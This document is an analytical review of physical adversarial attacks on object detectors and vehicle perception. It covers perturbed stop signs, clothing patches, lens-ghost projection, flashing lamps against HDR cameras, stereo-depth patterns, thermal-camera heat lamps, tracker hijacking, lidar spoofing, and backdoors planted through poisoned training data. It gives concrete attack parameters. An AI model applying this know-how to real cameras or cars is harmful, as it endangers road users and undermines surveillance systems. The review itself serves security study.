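Lu and colleagues supported the premise about limited views by photographing printed stop signs from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. At 0.5 metres, YOLO detected 65% of the clean signs but only 29% of those perturbed with an iterative attack. At 1.5 metres, it detected 28% and 27%, so the attack had almost no effect, although the detector was already missing most of the clean signs, which left little room for the attack to lower the rate. They then attached printed signs to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen. The detector rarely misread the perturbed signs, though it once mistook one for a sports ball in two frames.

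In one of Lu and colleagues' experiments, however, signs perturbed with the fast gradient sign method to fool a classifier were more effective from further away. The recognition rate was 70% of the clean rate at 0.5 metres and 23% at 1.5 metres. They attributed this to coarser patterns, which survive distance better. They did not optimize any of their attacks for more than one view, so the experiments could not show how well a pattern designed for many views would work. They raised that question themselves and said that if no pattern could work across many views, adversarial examples might be only a curiosity.

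Eykholt and colleagues put black and white graffiti-like stickers on a real stop sign, and a classifier read it as a 45 mph speed limit sign in every laboratory image and in 84.8% of the frames they sampled from a moving car. But they had cropped each image to the sign by hand, so they had not tested detectors, which must also locate the sign. In October 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues ran the detectors YOLO and Faster R-CNN on the same images and videos in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*. Both found the altered signs about as well as unaltered ones.

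Lu and colleagues' explanation is still a good account of why a result on a classifier does not carry over to a detector. The classifier receives a tightly cropped and resized image of the sign, which removes much of the variation in distance and angle. A detector places its own boxes, never quite accurately, so the pattern's position inside them varies. It also uses the sign's surroundings, which cropping removes. Lu and colleagues claimed only that there was no evidence of a physical pattern that fooled a detector, not that detectors were immune.

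That changed within two months. In December, *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers* (2017), from Eykholt's group, described a printed sign and stickers that fooled YOLO. The same month, the sceptics Lu, Sibai and Fabry published *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (2017), in which they fooled both YOLO and Faster R-CNN, including with physical objects, although the changes had to be large.

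The full study by Eykholt and colleagues followed in 2018 and compared a poster covering the whole sign with stickers on a real sign, at distances of up to 30 feet (9 metres). The table shows the share of video frames in which the detector missed the sign.

| Pattern, optimized on YOLOv2 | Detector tested | Laboratory | Outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster | YOLOv2 | 85.6% | 72.5% |
| Stickers | YOLOv2 | 85.0% | 63.5% |
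| Poster | Faster R-CNN | 85.9% | 40.2% |

Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018), in *ShapeShifter*, attacked Faster R-CNN with full knowledge of the model. They changed only the red part of stop signs, so that people could still read the word STOP, and averaged the loss over transformations and all the regions that the detector proposed. In indoor photographs taken from 5 to 40 feet and at angles of up to 60 degrees, one sign made "person" the highest-scoring detection in 87% of cases. They also filmed the signs from a moving car and report that the signs consistently fooled the detector.

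Both attacks disprove the premise that a perturbation works only from some views. A moving camera still sees many views, but this no longer helps the defender because the attacker has already averaged over them.

The majority vote is harder to assess because neither team ran one. A vote over a whole approach fails if the detector misses the sign in more than half of the frames. At the outdoor miss rates, a vote using YOLOv2 would fail against both the poster (72.5%) and the stickers (63.5%), while one using Faster R-CNN would still find the sign with the poster (40.2%). A vote over a short window can fail at a lower miss rate if the misses are consecutive. If a detector misses 40 frames out of 100 and all 40 are the last before the junction, a vote over the most recent 20 will not find the sign. Eykholt and colleagues left moving vehicles to later work, so their outdoor figures don't show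 how the misses would be distributed during a real approach. Whether a car would then fail to stop depends on much more than its detector.

Lu and colleagues were right about the patterns that existed in July 2017, but their findings didn't justify reassurance, because they had tested attacks that nobody had adapted to a moving camera.

### From signs to people

People are harder to hide from a detector than stop signs because they bend, turn and look different from one another, while stop signs are flat, rigid and nearly identical. In *Fooling Automated Surveillance Cameras* (2019), Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé hid people from YOLOv2 with a printed square held in front of the body. A comparison in *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues, 2026) lists the patch as 40 by 40 centimetres and reports that it cut average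 precision for people from 100% to 25.5%. The starting value is 100% because studies of this kind usually treat the detector's output on the clean images as the correct answer. The patch worked only when it was over the torso.

Printed clothing came next. The review of the field in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (Yan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes T-shirts designed by adding simulated creases to the transformations, and later garments designed by optimizing textures on 3D models of the wearer. Other researchers optimized textures on 3D models of vehicles to make camouflage that works from several sides.

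These patterns tend to be garish, so a guard who looks at the screen would notice them. Some attackers therefore search only among the outputs of an image generator trained on natural pictures, to find patches that might pass for ordinary prints. It is unclear how much this weakens the patch. Yan and colleagues found that such a patch was weaker than the 2019 patch, leaving YOLOv3 with an mAP of 35 rather than 14. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*, found the opposite on different images, mostly of driving scenes. The natural-looking patch made YOLOv3 completely miss at least one person in 38% of images, compared with 27% for the 2019 patch.

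The measured effect of the 2019 patch depends especially heavily on the test images. Bagley and colleagues reproduced its effect almost exactly on INRIA, a collection of photographs of people, where it cut YOLOv2's AP to 25%. Across the eight other collections that Cao and colleagues used, YOLOv2 kept an mAP of 76% with the 2019 patch and 82% with a patch of random noise. Seven of the eight contain driving images, in which people and anything they carry take up less of the picture. A patch that nearly hides someone close to a surveillance camera may therefore work little better than random colours when the person is on a road.

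### Patches for detectors the attacker has never seen

Most of these patches are designed for an attacker who has the detector's weights. In 2025 and 2026, researchers tried to make patches without the weights, but almost all of their results come from digital tests, in which a program pastes the patch into stored photographs.

Cao and colleagues optimized a patch on a single detector and tested it on others. They also questioned the usual measure, mAP, because a patch can lower it by breaking a person's box into fragments or shrinking it to the head and shoulders, and a car would still brake for what remains. They therefore count an image as a success only if at least one person has no box touching them. T-SEA, a strong earlier attack built on YOLOv2, cut Faster R-CNN's mAP to 53, compared with 83 for random noise. By the stricter count, T-SEA succeeded in 26% of images and noise in 23%,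 so nearly all the apparent damage was to the quality of the boxes.

The patch by Cao and colleagues, also built on YOLOv2, reached a 47% success rate on Faster R-CNN. Its lowest rate was 31% on YOLOv4, where noise reached 18%. They count an attack as successful even if it hides only one person in a crowd.

The same objection applies to the patch by Yan and colleagues, whose loss rewards moving boxes away from people as well as lowering scores. Their patch has the lowest mAP figures of this group. They tested it between all pairs of eight detectors, and no pair had an mAP above 45% on INRIA. Their text and table are inconsistent about which detectors were the sources and which the victims, so the direction of transfer for any one pair is uncertain.

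Results from Bagley and colleagues suggest that larger models resist patches better. With their patch, built on YOLOv2, the smallest version of YOLOv5 had an average precision (AP) of 27% and the largest had 78%. DETR's AP fell to 49%, though random noise alone lowered it to 78%. Faster R-CNN had an AP of 69%.

Training a patch on several detectors at once is another way to help it transfer to new ones. Zhu and colleagues trained a patch on two of their three detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, so only the third, an older one-stage detector called SSD, tested transfer. The patch lowered SSD's mAP on COCO to 32, compared with 52 to 57 for plain white, grey or random patches. A patch made with the 2019 method on YOLOv5 alone lowered it to 37, so the second detector and the other refinements together lowered it by a further five points.

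MohajerAnsari and colleagues avoid transfer by querying the target detector and observing its scores. Their method suppressed the main object in 77.5% of images on YOLOv5, 89.7% on Faster R-CNN and 59.1% on YOLOS, a transformer. The median on YOLOv5 was 1,079 queries. They also report a median of 49, which appears to count rounds of 22 queries. Each patch is fitted to a single image, so these rates apply to an attacker who can edit the picture and retry about a thousand times, not to someone who prints one patch and walks past a camera.

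The physical tests in the same five works are much smaller.

| Work | Physical test | Detector | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | A4 sheet on the chest of a person standing still, filmed from a car at about 7 km/h | YOLOv4-tiny | No detection for up to 2.30 seconds, against 0.17 to 0.40 for three older patches |
| Bagley and colleagues | Screen in front of cardboard figures, 2 to 9 metres | YOLOv2, the training model | Usually lower scores than with the 2019 patch, but erratic |
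| Yan and colleagues | 24-centimetre patch at 0.5 to 1.5 metres and up to 30 degrees, 20 trials per setting | Not named | Rates only in a graph |
| Zhu and colleagues | Printed patches on people and vehicles, indoors and outdoors | Not named | Example pictures, no rate |
| MohajerAnsari and colleagues | Patch on a bottle, four shots from 40 to 54 centimetres | YOLOv5 | Wrong label in two shots, "bottle" in a misplaced or low-confidence box in the other two |

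Bagley and colleagues are the most candid about how patches perform when moved from digital tests to the physical world. They also ran physical tests on unseen detectors, but write that the results "were not good enough to be reported". They showed their patch on real people too, and it failed in most cases where the wearer turned or moved. The distances Yan and colleagues chose favour the attacker, since a surveillance camera is rarely within 1.5 metres of a person's chest.

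The road test by Cao and colleagues comes closest to a realistic attack. The detector's 2.3-second lapse, about 4.5 metres of travel at 7 km/h, covered the last few metres before the car reached the person. A car at 50 km/h would cross that distance in a third of a second, so detections further out would matter more. The description of the test also doesn't identify the model on which the printed patch was optimized, so the test is weak evidence that patches transfer between models.

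None of the five works therefore reports a physical success rate for a printed patch against a named detector that was clearly not used to make the patch. The 2018 stop sign poster still provides a better figure, with a success rate that fell from 85.9% indoors to 40.2% outdoors. Digital transfer is now well established. Physical transfer also happens, but these works give little evidence of how often.

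### A patterned car and Flock's cameras

In August 2026, the researcher Bill Swearingen showed a car with a pattern designed to counter the detection algorithms of Flock, a US company whose roadside cameras log passing vehicles and their number plates. Vehicle camouflage is an established kind of attack, and a car carries a pattern better than a T-shirt does because it is large and does not crease.

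Whether such a car shows that a deployed system fails depends on what was tested. If a public detector such as YOLO misses the car in a photograph, the result applies only to that detector. If a network taken from one of the company's cameras misses it in a photograph, the result applies to the company's model, but not yet to the camera, which has its own lens, exposure and night-time lighting. To show that the system fails, someone would have to drive the car past a working camera, with and without the pattern, and compare what the system recorded.

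The last comparison matters because this kind of camera can register a car in more than one way. Software that looks for plates separately may log a plate even when the vehicle detector finds nothing, but software that searches only inside vehicle boxes misses the plate whenever it misses the vehicle. A test on a public detector doesn't show which design a camera uses. Success on a public detector is also a poor predictor of success on an unknown one. The stop-sign poster was much less effective outdoors on Faster R-CNN, and Bagley and colleagues' patches did badly on unseen models in the laboratory.

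Without records from a working Flock camera, a patterned car is evidence that detectors of the same general kind are vulnerable, and a reason to test Flock's. If the company claimed that its cameras were unaffected, it would need to support that claim with the same drive-past comparison. Even a successful pattern would suit only some attackers, because it may make the car more memorable to passers-by while keeping it out of the database.

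## Sensors, tracking and braking: the system around the detector

A car goes through many steps to stop for a stop sign. Light from the sign passes through a lens to a sensor, and image processing turns the sensor's readings into a picture. The detector turns the picture into a list of boxes. A tracker links the boxes from successive frames into objects with a position and a speed, a planner decides what the car should do, and a controller applies the brakes.

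A detector error is a difference between the detector's list of boxes and the correct list for the image it received. A system-level effect is a change in the whole machine's behavior, such as driving over a stop line. Either can occur without the other. A car may still stop in time after its detector misses a sign in ten frames. It may also brake unnecessarily when the detector describes an image correctly but the image misrepresents the road.

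### Light thrown into the lens

When a bright lamp shines into a camera, some of the light bounces between the lens elements before it reaches the sensor and leaves faint polygons, called ghosts, in the picture. *GhostImage* (Man, Li and Gerdes, 2020) used a projector to put images inside these ghosts. In one demonstration, YOLOv3 detected a stop sign that existed only as projected light.

A ghost appears away from its source in the picture, so it can cover an object without the projector standing in front of that object. Shining the image straight at the camera would require the projector to stand there. If the projector is at point A in the picture and the centre is at O, the ghost lies at O − (A − O)/r, where r is constant for each ghost. With r = 2, a projector 200 pixels left of the centre produces a ghost 100 pixels to the right. Automatic exposure helps the attacker because the camera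 darkens the picture in response to the bright projector, which makes the ghost stand out from its background.

Distance is the main limit on the attack. Man and colleagues replaced the projector's lens with an $80 camera lens and could then fit an image of 32 by 32 projector pixels into a ghost from one metre away. Each doubling of the distance halves the image's width and height, which leaves 8 by 8 pixels at four metres. Success rates reached 100% at short range and fell sharply with distance, although an attacker who knew the classifier's weights could search for patterns that worked at low resolution. The attacker also has to keep the projector aimed at the camera, which is much easier with a fixed surveillance camera than with one on a passing car.

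### Cameras that merge several exposures

Many cameras take several exposures of different lengths for each frame and merge them, so that both bright and dark areas stay visible. This technique, called temporal high dynamic range (HDR), assumes that the light stays the same across the exposures. In *Lights, Camera, Attack*, Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026) broke this assumption with a flashing lamp.

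Domeke and colleagues cite a sensor with exposures of about 0.8, 6.25 and 50 milliseconds. Their lamp flashed 120 times a second, a rate they chose because it is a multiple of the common frame rates 24, 30 and 60. At that rate, the lamp emits a short pulse every 8.3 milliseconds. The long exposure always captures six pulses, the middle one captures a pulse about three times in four, and the short one about one time in ten. The merging software then receives three pictures that imply different brightness levels for the same scene. The attacker doesn't need to know the exposure schedule or synchronize the lamp with the camera.

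They tested seven cameras indoors, in low light, with a 2-watt lamp two metres away. To separate the effect of timing from that of brightness, they compared the attack with steady light of the same measured strength and with flashes at random frequencies. On an iPhone 16 Pro, half of the frames were at least 80% darker than under steady light, and a quarter were that much darker than under random flashes. On a Wyze security camera, about a third of the frames were that much darker in both comparisons. These percentages overstate how much the attack darkens an unlit scene. In one comparison on the Wyze camera, median brightness was 11.2 with no lamp, 68.2 under steady light and 9.0 under attack, so most of the darkening relative to steady light was the loss of the lamp's usual brightening.

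Other cameras reacted differently, mostly by brightening or losing contrast in parts of the picture. With a camera that took only one exposure per frame, over a quarter of the frames were at least 50% darker than under steady light, though only 1% were at least 80% darker. Merging exposures therefore doesn't explain the whole effect.

The test closest to real vehicle use placed the lamp three metres in front of a parked car fitted with a comma 3X, a driver-assistance device that runs the OpenPilot software. OpenPilot normally displayed a green path on an open road and a red one when an object blocked the way, but under attack it displayed neither. The area around a traffic cone was at least 50% darker in 23% of frames, but a pedestrian became brighter and contrasted more with the background. Domeke and colleagues do not claim that detection, planning or braking failed, and a test in a parked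 car could not have shown that. In their simulations, the effect dropped sharply beyond about ten metres and was slight in daylight.

### Patterns that shift distance

A detector's box shows where an object is in the picture but not how far away it is. Some machines measure distance with a stereo camera, which has two lenses side by side. Software finds the same point in both pictures and measures how far it has shifted sideways. Nearer points shift more. With lenses 12 centimetres apart and a focal length of 700 pixels, the distance in metres is 84 divided by the shift in pixels, so a car 7 metres away shifts by 12 pixels. If stripes that repeat every 4 pixels cover the back of the car, shifts of 8, 12 and 16 pixels match almost equally well, and the software may place the car at 10.5 or 5.25 metres instead of 7.

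Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion of Depth*, used such patterns to control the estimated depth of real obstacles. On the ZED2, a commercial stereo camera, they could make an obstacle appear up to 20 metres further away or 12 metres closer. They also tested the Intel RealSense D435 camera, two conventional matching algorithms and three neural networks, and found a similar weakness in the networks. In a real driving set-up, a half-second attack triggered emergency braking in a widely used driving framework. The team projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, according to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026). This system-level effect involved no detector error, because the vehicle ahead was real and only its estimated distance was wrong.

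Repetition alone does not always distort the distance estimate. *DepthVanish* (2025) reports that a patch with a simple repeated pattern produced an estimate of 7.1 metres when the true distance was 7. Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues trace the weakness to how stereo cameras sample pixels and calibrate their two images, so the pattern's spacing on the sensor may matter more than its spacing in print. Sara Rampazzi, who led the research, calls this a safety problem as well as a security one, because ordinary objects such as fences can cause the same error.

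### Heat and thermal cameras

*The Heat is On*, presented by Bhupathiraju, Xie and colleagues at a security conference in February 2026, examined attacks on thermal cameras, which seem a natural remedy for detectors that miss people after dark. It attacked three cameras (the FLIR Boson, InfiRay T2S and FPV XK-C130) with a $20 ceramic heat lamp made for terrariums and found three flaws, all in steps before the detector.

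One flaw is in how the camera converts temperatures into 256 levels of grey. It normally limits how many of those levels the most common temperatures take up, which preserves detail. When temperatures in a scene vary widely, none is common enough to reach that limit, and the camera spreads the grey levels evenly from the coldest point to the hottest. If the coldest point reads 0, the hottest 100 and a pedestrian 80, the pedestrian gets grey level 204 out of 255. Adding a lamp that reads 1,000 anywhere in the picture lowers the pedestrian to level 20. On the T2S, a lamp two metres from the camera reduced a pedestrian's brightness by 91%, and one at 20 metres reduced it by half.

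With the cameras on a car travelling at 40 km/h and a pedestrian standing next to the lamp, three detectors missed the pedestrian in every Boson image. With the XK-C130, which uses a different proprietary algorithm, they missed the pedestrian in 43% to 78% of images. However, for the night-time crossing tests, Bhupathiraju, Xie and colleagues set the Boson's limit so that the simple stretch, its vulnerable state, would occur. At a limit of 2,500, within the usual range, 19% of images in a large driving collection and 61% in another collection were in this state, so it is common, but an attacker cannot count on it.

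Another flaw can make detectors report a pedestrian who is not there. Every few minutes, the camera recalculates a correction for each pixel to remove its own drift. If a lamp masked with foil in the shape of a person is in view at that moment, the camera treats the warm shape as noise and subtracts it from later pictures, leaving a human-shaped patch until the next correction. With the car moving at 40 km/h, detectors reported the false pedestrian at least 92% of the time with the T2S and at least 55% with the Boson. The attacker first had to get to 50 centimetres from the T2S or three metres from the Boson, for instance while the car waited at a traffic light.

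The remaining flaw allows an attack similar to GhostImage. Ghosts in a thermal camera keep the shape of their source, so a person-shaped lamp leaves a person-shaped ghost. The attack worked only within a metre or two. When a small robot vehicle drove towards the lamp at 2.5 km/h, two of the three detectors reported the ghost in fewer than 30% of cases. All of these tests measured detections rather than braking.

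### What a proof about the input leaves out

An attacker who can touch the vehicle has a simpler option. *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches* (Laskov, 2026) describes a "perspective-shift attack" that researchers from Munich presented in August 2026, in which the attacker sticks a special tape over a camera or a lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. Anyone who walks past a parked car can reach both kinds of sensor. Laskov gives no success rates, so it is hard to judge how well the attack works.

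These attacks limit what a mathematical guarantee about a detector can establish, because the guarantee starts from a recorded image. Like a sticker, a heat lamp changes the image by far more than a small ε allows (184 levels for the pedestrian in the example above), but proving stability for larger changes would not solve the problem. If the pedestrian is already missing from the recorded image, the proof may guarantee only that the detector will keep reporting an empty road.

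Encrypting the link between camera and computer doesn't help either, because the false light enters the camera before there is any data to encrypt. A guarantee about the network therefore needs separate evidence about how the lens, sensor and image processing form its input, and that evidence has to cover light shone by an attacker as well as bad weather.

### Why a tracker survives missed frames

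Detectors sometimes miss objects even without an attack, so designers keep the car from losing track of a pedestrian after one missed detection. A tracker predicts where each known object should be in the next frame and looks for a box near that place. If it finds none, it keeps the object for a while based on the prediction. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) describes a common rule in which the tracker creates a track after H detections in a row and deletes it after R misses in a row. In Apollo, Baidu's driving software, H is 4 and R is 6.

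Suppose the tracker already has a track for a stop sign when an attack starts hiding the sign in four out of every five frames. The attack succeeds in 80% of frames, but there are never more than four misses in a row, so the tracker keeps the track and the car can stop as usual. If the same pattern of misses begins before the track exists, the tracker never gets four detections in a row, so it never creates a track and the car may not stop.

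The order of the misses also matters. If the detector misses the sign in each frame independently with a probability of 80%, six misses in a row occur after 14 frames on average, or 0.7 seconds at 20 frames per second. Four detections in a row take 780 frames on average, or 39 seconds. At a miss rate of 50%, six misses in a row take about 6 seconds and four detections in a row take about 1.5 seconds, so the tracker usually finds the sign and keeps it for a while. A success rate averaged over frames predicts the car's behavior poorly unless the timing of the misses is also reported.

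### Stop signs in a simulated car

Wang, Luo and colleagues were the first to test systematically whether published stop-sign attacks would make a car run the sign. They printed signs from three attacks: the stickers of Eykholt and colleagues and two later designs, SIB and FTE. They placed each sign at the roadside, filmed it from 45 metres down to 4 metres, and measured how often the targeted detector missed it in each distance range. In a driving simulator, they then removed the sign from the detector's output at the same rates. The simulated car also had a standard tracker, Apollo's planner and a speed controller of the kind OpenPilot uses. They ran each combination ten times at each speed, from 25 to 35 mph (40 to 56 km/h).

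None of the published attacks caused a violation at speeds where the car reliably stopped for a clean sign. The attacks worked mostly at long range, where the car did not yet need to brake. At 30 mph the braking distance is about 15 metres, and YOLOv3 still detected the SIB sign in 90% of frames between 15 and 20 metres.

The attacks' success rates were also misleadingly high. YOLOv2 missed the sign with stickers in 71% of frames on average over all distances. But it never detected even the clean sign beyond 20 metres, and the attack was still credited with almost 100% success in the five of nine distance ranges beyond that point.

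Wang, Luo and colleagues then redesigned the attacks for the whole car. They optimized the patterns only for distances where a missed detection could change the outcome, from the braking distance to the furthest point at which the detector recognizes a clean sign. They also matched the mix of sign sizes to what a camera records as the car approaches, whereas earlier attacks had given every size equal weight. A sign grows slowly in the picture when it is far away and quickly when it is near, so small sizes appear in many more frames than large ones.

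| Attack and detector | Frames in which the original hid the sign | Violations with the original | Violations with the redesigned attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stickers, YOLOv2 | 71.2% | 0% | 100% at 25 mph |
| FTE, YOLOv3 | 53.3% | 0% | 40% at 25 mph, 100% at 30 mph |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 41.0% | 0% | 10% at 25 mph, 80% at 30 mph, 100% at 35 mph |

The redesigned FTE attack on YOLOv5 hid the sign in 62% of frames, fewer than the original stickers did on YOLOv2, yet at 35 mph it caused a violation in every run. The zeros in the table are therefore good evidence that attacks designed for a detector alone fail, but little evidence that attacks designed for the whole car would also fail.

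The zero violation rates also depend on hard braking. When Wang, Luo and colleagues limited deceleration to a comfortable 3.4 metres per second squared, the original FTE attack caused violations in 20% of runs at 35 mph with Apollo's tracker settings and in 50% with those of Autoware, another driving system. A car braking this gently from 35 mph needs about 36 metres to stop, and YOLOv5 often misses even a clean sign at that range. In this test, the researchers compared the attack with their own redesigned version rather than with a clean sign, so some of the violations may be due to the detector's short range.

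The results were worse for pedestrians than for stop signs. An existing adversarial T-shirt design, used unchanged, led to collisions in 60% to 100% of simulated runs at 35 mph, depending on the detector.

The simulation's main weakness is that it dropped frames independently within each distance range. On a real approach, misses may come in clusters, for example while the sign is at an angle at which the attack works well. A cluster of six misses deletes the track even if the average miss rate is low, so the simulation may have underestimated the effect of some of the original attacks.

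### Signs and commercial cars

Tests on production cars are rarer. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign-recognition system, using altered speed-limit signs. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) describes the broadest test so far. Wang, Xie and colleagues borrowed or rented four recent cars from brands among the 15 best-selling in the US, and agreed with the manufacturers not to reveal which car was which.

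The attackers in this test knew nothing about the cars' software. Wang, Xie and colleagues built the same three kinds of attack on two public detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, to hide stop signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs. Two of the cars recognized stop signs and three recognized speed limits, which made 30 combinations of attack, public detector, car and sign. The researchers tested each combination three times, driving at 5 mph on the roof of a car park. An attack counted as successful if the car's display failed to show the sign when the driver would need it.

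The attack succeeded every time in two of the 30 combinations, both involving the stop-sign function of the same car, and failed every time in the other 28. The overall success rate was 6.7%, whereas the original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for transfer between detectors. Hiding attacks evidently do not generally work against commercial cars, but an attacker who could try several printed signs on one car model might find one that works reliably.

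The low speed probably helped the cars recognise the sign. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover the last 50 metres at 5 mph, but less than 4 at 30 mph, so the software had far more frames in which to find the sign. A missing symbol on a display is also less serious than a missed stop, since the driver can still see the road.

Wang, Xie and colleagues suggest that the failures occur because some cars remember a sign after it disappears from view. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot where it had stood. Three of the four cars still treated the sign as present, though a typical tracker would have dropped it within three seconds. A hiding attack on such a car has to work during the whole approach, because the car stores the sign if the detector detects it for even one second.

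This can explain only part of the result, because the car without this memory resisted all six attacks tested on it, while the car that failed twice had it. Differences between the public detectors and the cars' own networks probably matter at least as much.

### How the system can help an attacker

The memory that makes real signs harder to hide also makes false ones easier to plant. If a vehicle has m separate chances to store a sign as it approaches, and an attack succeeds at each with probability x, the attack hides a real sign with probability xᵐ and plants a false one with probability 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ. For x = 0.5 and m = 5, these probabilities are 3% and 97%. Averaging the attack's success rate over frames would give 50% for both.

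Wang, Xie and colleagues applied this model to printed signs that they had filmed outdoors. When the attacker had full knowledge of the detector, SIB's success rate at hiding a stop sign was 87% per frame but 45% for the whole approach. Its companion attack, which makes a false stop sign appear, reached 88% for the whole approach, and 64% when they transferred it to other detectors. The model makes the doubtful assumption that the chances of success in each frame are independent. If a pattern works for the whole approach on some days and not at all on others, perhaps because of the light, hiding is easier and planting harder than the formulas suggest. They also tested only hiding attacks on the four cars, so for commercial vehicles it is still a prediction that planting a sign is easier than hiding one.

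Trackers have a similar weakness. With Apollo's settings, a phantom pedestrian that appears in four consecutive frames gets a track, which the tracker keeps until it has counted six misses. One research tracker that Wang, Luo and colleagues tested keeps a track until it has counted 40, so at 20 frames per second a phantom's track lasts for two seconds after the attack stops. In an attack called tracker hijacking, the attacker shifts the box of a real car sideways for a few frames. The tracker infers that the car is moving sideways and may keep predicting that movement after the attack ends. Requiring more misses before dropping a track therefore makes it harder for an attacker to hide a real object, but easier to mislead the tracker about what is there or how it is moving.

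Delay weakens the tracker even when every box is correct. When a flooding attack like Phantom Sponges cuts the frame rate from 40 to 16 per second, Apollo's rule takes a quarter of a second to create a track instead of a tenth. A car at 35 mph travels more than two metres in the extra time, and the delay in processing each frame adds to that distance.

### Whether lidar or radar settles the matter

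Adding a different kind of sensor stops some attacks. A flashing lamp that ruins a camera's picture has no effect on radar or lidar, so a car that combines a camera with either one may still detect an obstacle. Domeke and colleagues make this point about their own attack, but add that neither radar nor lidar reliably shows what a sign means, what colour a traffic light is or where the lane markings are.

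Lidar can also be attacked. Laser Focus World's *LiDAR sensors have fixable security vulnerability* describes how researchers used a precisely timed laser to delete static obstacles and moving pedestrians from a lidar's data. In their simulations, the car kept accelerating towards a pedestrian it could no longer detect. The equipment is basic, but the attacker has to keep the laser on a moving target. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) shows that flat mirrors placed in the scene can mislead lidar without any electronics.

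Whether an attacker must deceive both the camera and the lidar depends on how the system combines their outputs. If the car brakes when either sensor detects an obstacle, the attacker must defeat both to hide a real obstacle, but can stop the car by creating a false one in either. If the car brakes only when both sensors detect an obstacle, false obstacles are less likely to stop it, but the attacker can cause a crash by hiding a real one from a single sensor.

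Neural networks that combine sensors learn their own weighting, which can be worse than either rule. Bhupathiraju, Xie and colleagues tested two networks that receive a thermal and an ordinary image of the same scene. They altered only the thermal image, so the pedestrian remained as visible as before in the ordinary one. Average precision for pedestrians, which had been at least 0.94 in both networks, fell by 0.80 in one and by 0.31 in the other. Thermal ghosts produced false pedestrians in up to 98% of images, with the highest rate in the network that had lost less precision. That network gives priority to thermal features, on the assumption that ordinary images are unhelpful in bad light.

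Attackers can also make false data from one sensor agree with true data from another. Gupta and Passerone describe the frustum attack on systems that combine camera and lidar. A camera measures an object's direction much more accurately than its distance, so an attacker can insert false lidar points in the same direction as a real car but at a different distance. The camera image shows a car in that direction, so the system accepts the wrong position. Its developers tested the attack on five camera-lidar models, covering several ways of merging the data.

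Redundancy can also disappear when the car needs it. Fog and rain shorten a lidar's range, and radar has too little resolution to show fine detail, which is why manufacturers add thermal cameras. An attacker who waits for fog before using a heat lamp faces fewer working sensors than the car's specification lists. Extra sensors make many attacks harder, but anyone who claims that they make a car secure has to state which sensors work in the conditions at hand, how the car resolves disagreements between them, and whether one attacker can reach several at once. The Munich tape attack works on both cameras and lidar, which suggests that an attacker may need little more than a few minutes beside a parked car to reach several sensors.

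## Backdoors and tampered models

The attacks described so far target a detector as its makers built it. An attacker can also tamper with the detector before it is installed by altering the training data, the training process or the finished weights. A backdoor is behaviour planted in a model in this way and activated by a trigger, such as a small printed square.

A trigger can look just like an adversarial patch, but it works for a different reason. A patch exploits an existing weakness in the model, so the attacker has to search for a pattern that works. With a trigger, the attacker can choose almost any pattern in advance, because the model is trained to respond to it. *BadDet* (Chan, Dong and colleagues, 2022), the study that introduced backdoor attacks on object detectors, mostly used a small chessboard, though everyday pictures such as a watermelon worked about as well. Testers can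 distinguish a trigger from a patch by showing the pattern to a detector trained on clean data. The chessboard made fewer than 5% of objects disappear from the output of clean detectors, compared with 55 to 80% for backdoored ones. However, a buyer seldom knows the pattern or has a clean version of the same model.

Ordinary accuracy tests miss a backdoor, just as they miss a weakness to printed patterns, because no test image contains the trigger and the attacker wants the model to do well without it. Trying every possible trigger is hopeless, since even a colour pattern of 9 by 9 pixels has 243 values with 256 levels each. Tampering may lower accuracy a little. In one experiment from 2026, a backdoored Faster R-CNN missed 98% of the objects that carried the trigger, but it scored 36.1 on COCO instead of 37.0, and someone who saw only the 36.1 would have had no reason to suspect a backdoor.

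### Poisoned images and altered labels

The simplest attack is data poisoning, which requires no access to the model. The attacker pastes a trigger into some training images, changes their labels to match the desired behaviour and releases the dataset. Training on this dataset reduces the loss on the altered images as well as the others, so the detector learns to respond to the trigger. Chan and colleagues poisoned the training data of Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3 so that the detectors would report people who weren't there, label other objects as "person" or miss people who were present.

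| Effect of the trigger | Change to the labels | Images poisoned | Success | Success after retraining on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invents a person | Add a "person" box around the trigger | 10% | 95–98% | 92–94% |
| Relabels the object it is on | Change that object's class to "person" | 30% | 59–88% | 18% |
| Relabels everything in the image | Change every object's class to "person" | 30% | 47–76% | 14–15% |
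| Hides the person it is on | Delete that person's box | 20% | 55–80% | 51–63% |

Making the detector report a person who wasn't there was the easiest attack, as one would expect if the attacker has to raise the score of only one of thousands of candidate detections. Chan and colleagues explain that the detector then has to learn only what the trigger looks like. To hide a person, it must learn to let the trigger cancel the person's features. Hiding a rare class, such as sheep, takes fewer poisoned images but works less well. With 1% of the images poisoned, the trigger hid 37% of sheep.

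The last column concerns the common practice of using weights from third parties. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2024) cites an industry survey in which 48.1% of participants did this. Chan and colleagues imitated the practice by training on poisoned COCO images and then retraining on clean VOC images. The backdoors that relabelled objects mostly faded, but those that made the detector report nonexistent people or miss real ones survived.

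### Control over training

Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026) found in *BadDet+* that success rates for relabelling attacks can mislead, because they count an attack as successful once a box with the wrong label appears, even if the detector also reports the right one. On COCO, the original BadDet attack succeeded by this measure over 99% of the time against three detectors, but the detectors still reported the correct label for 45 to 76% of the objects. A car whose detector labels one sign as both "stop sign" and "speed limit" may still stop.

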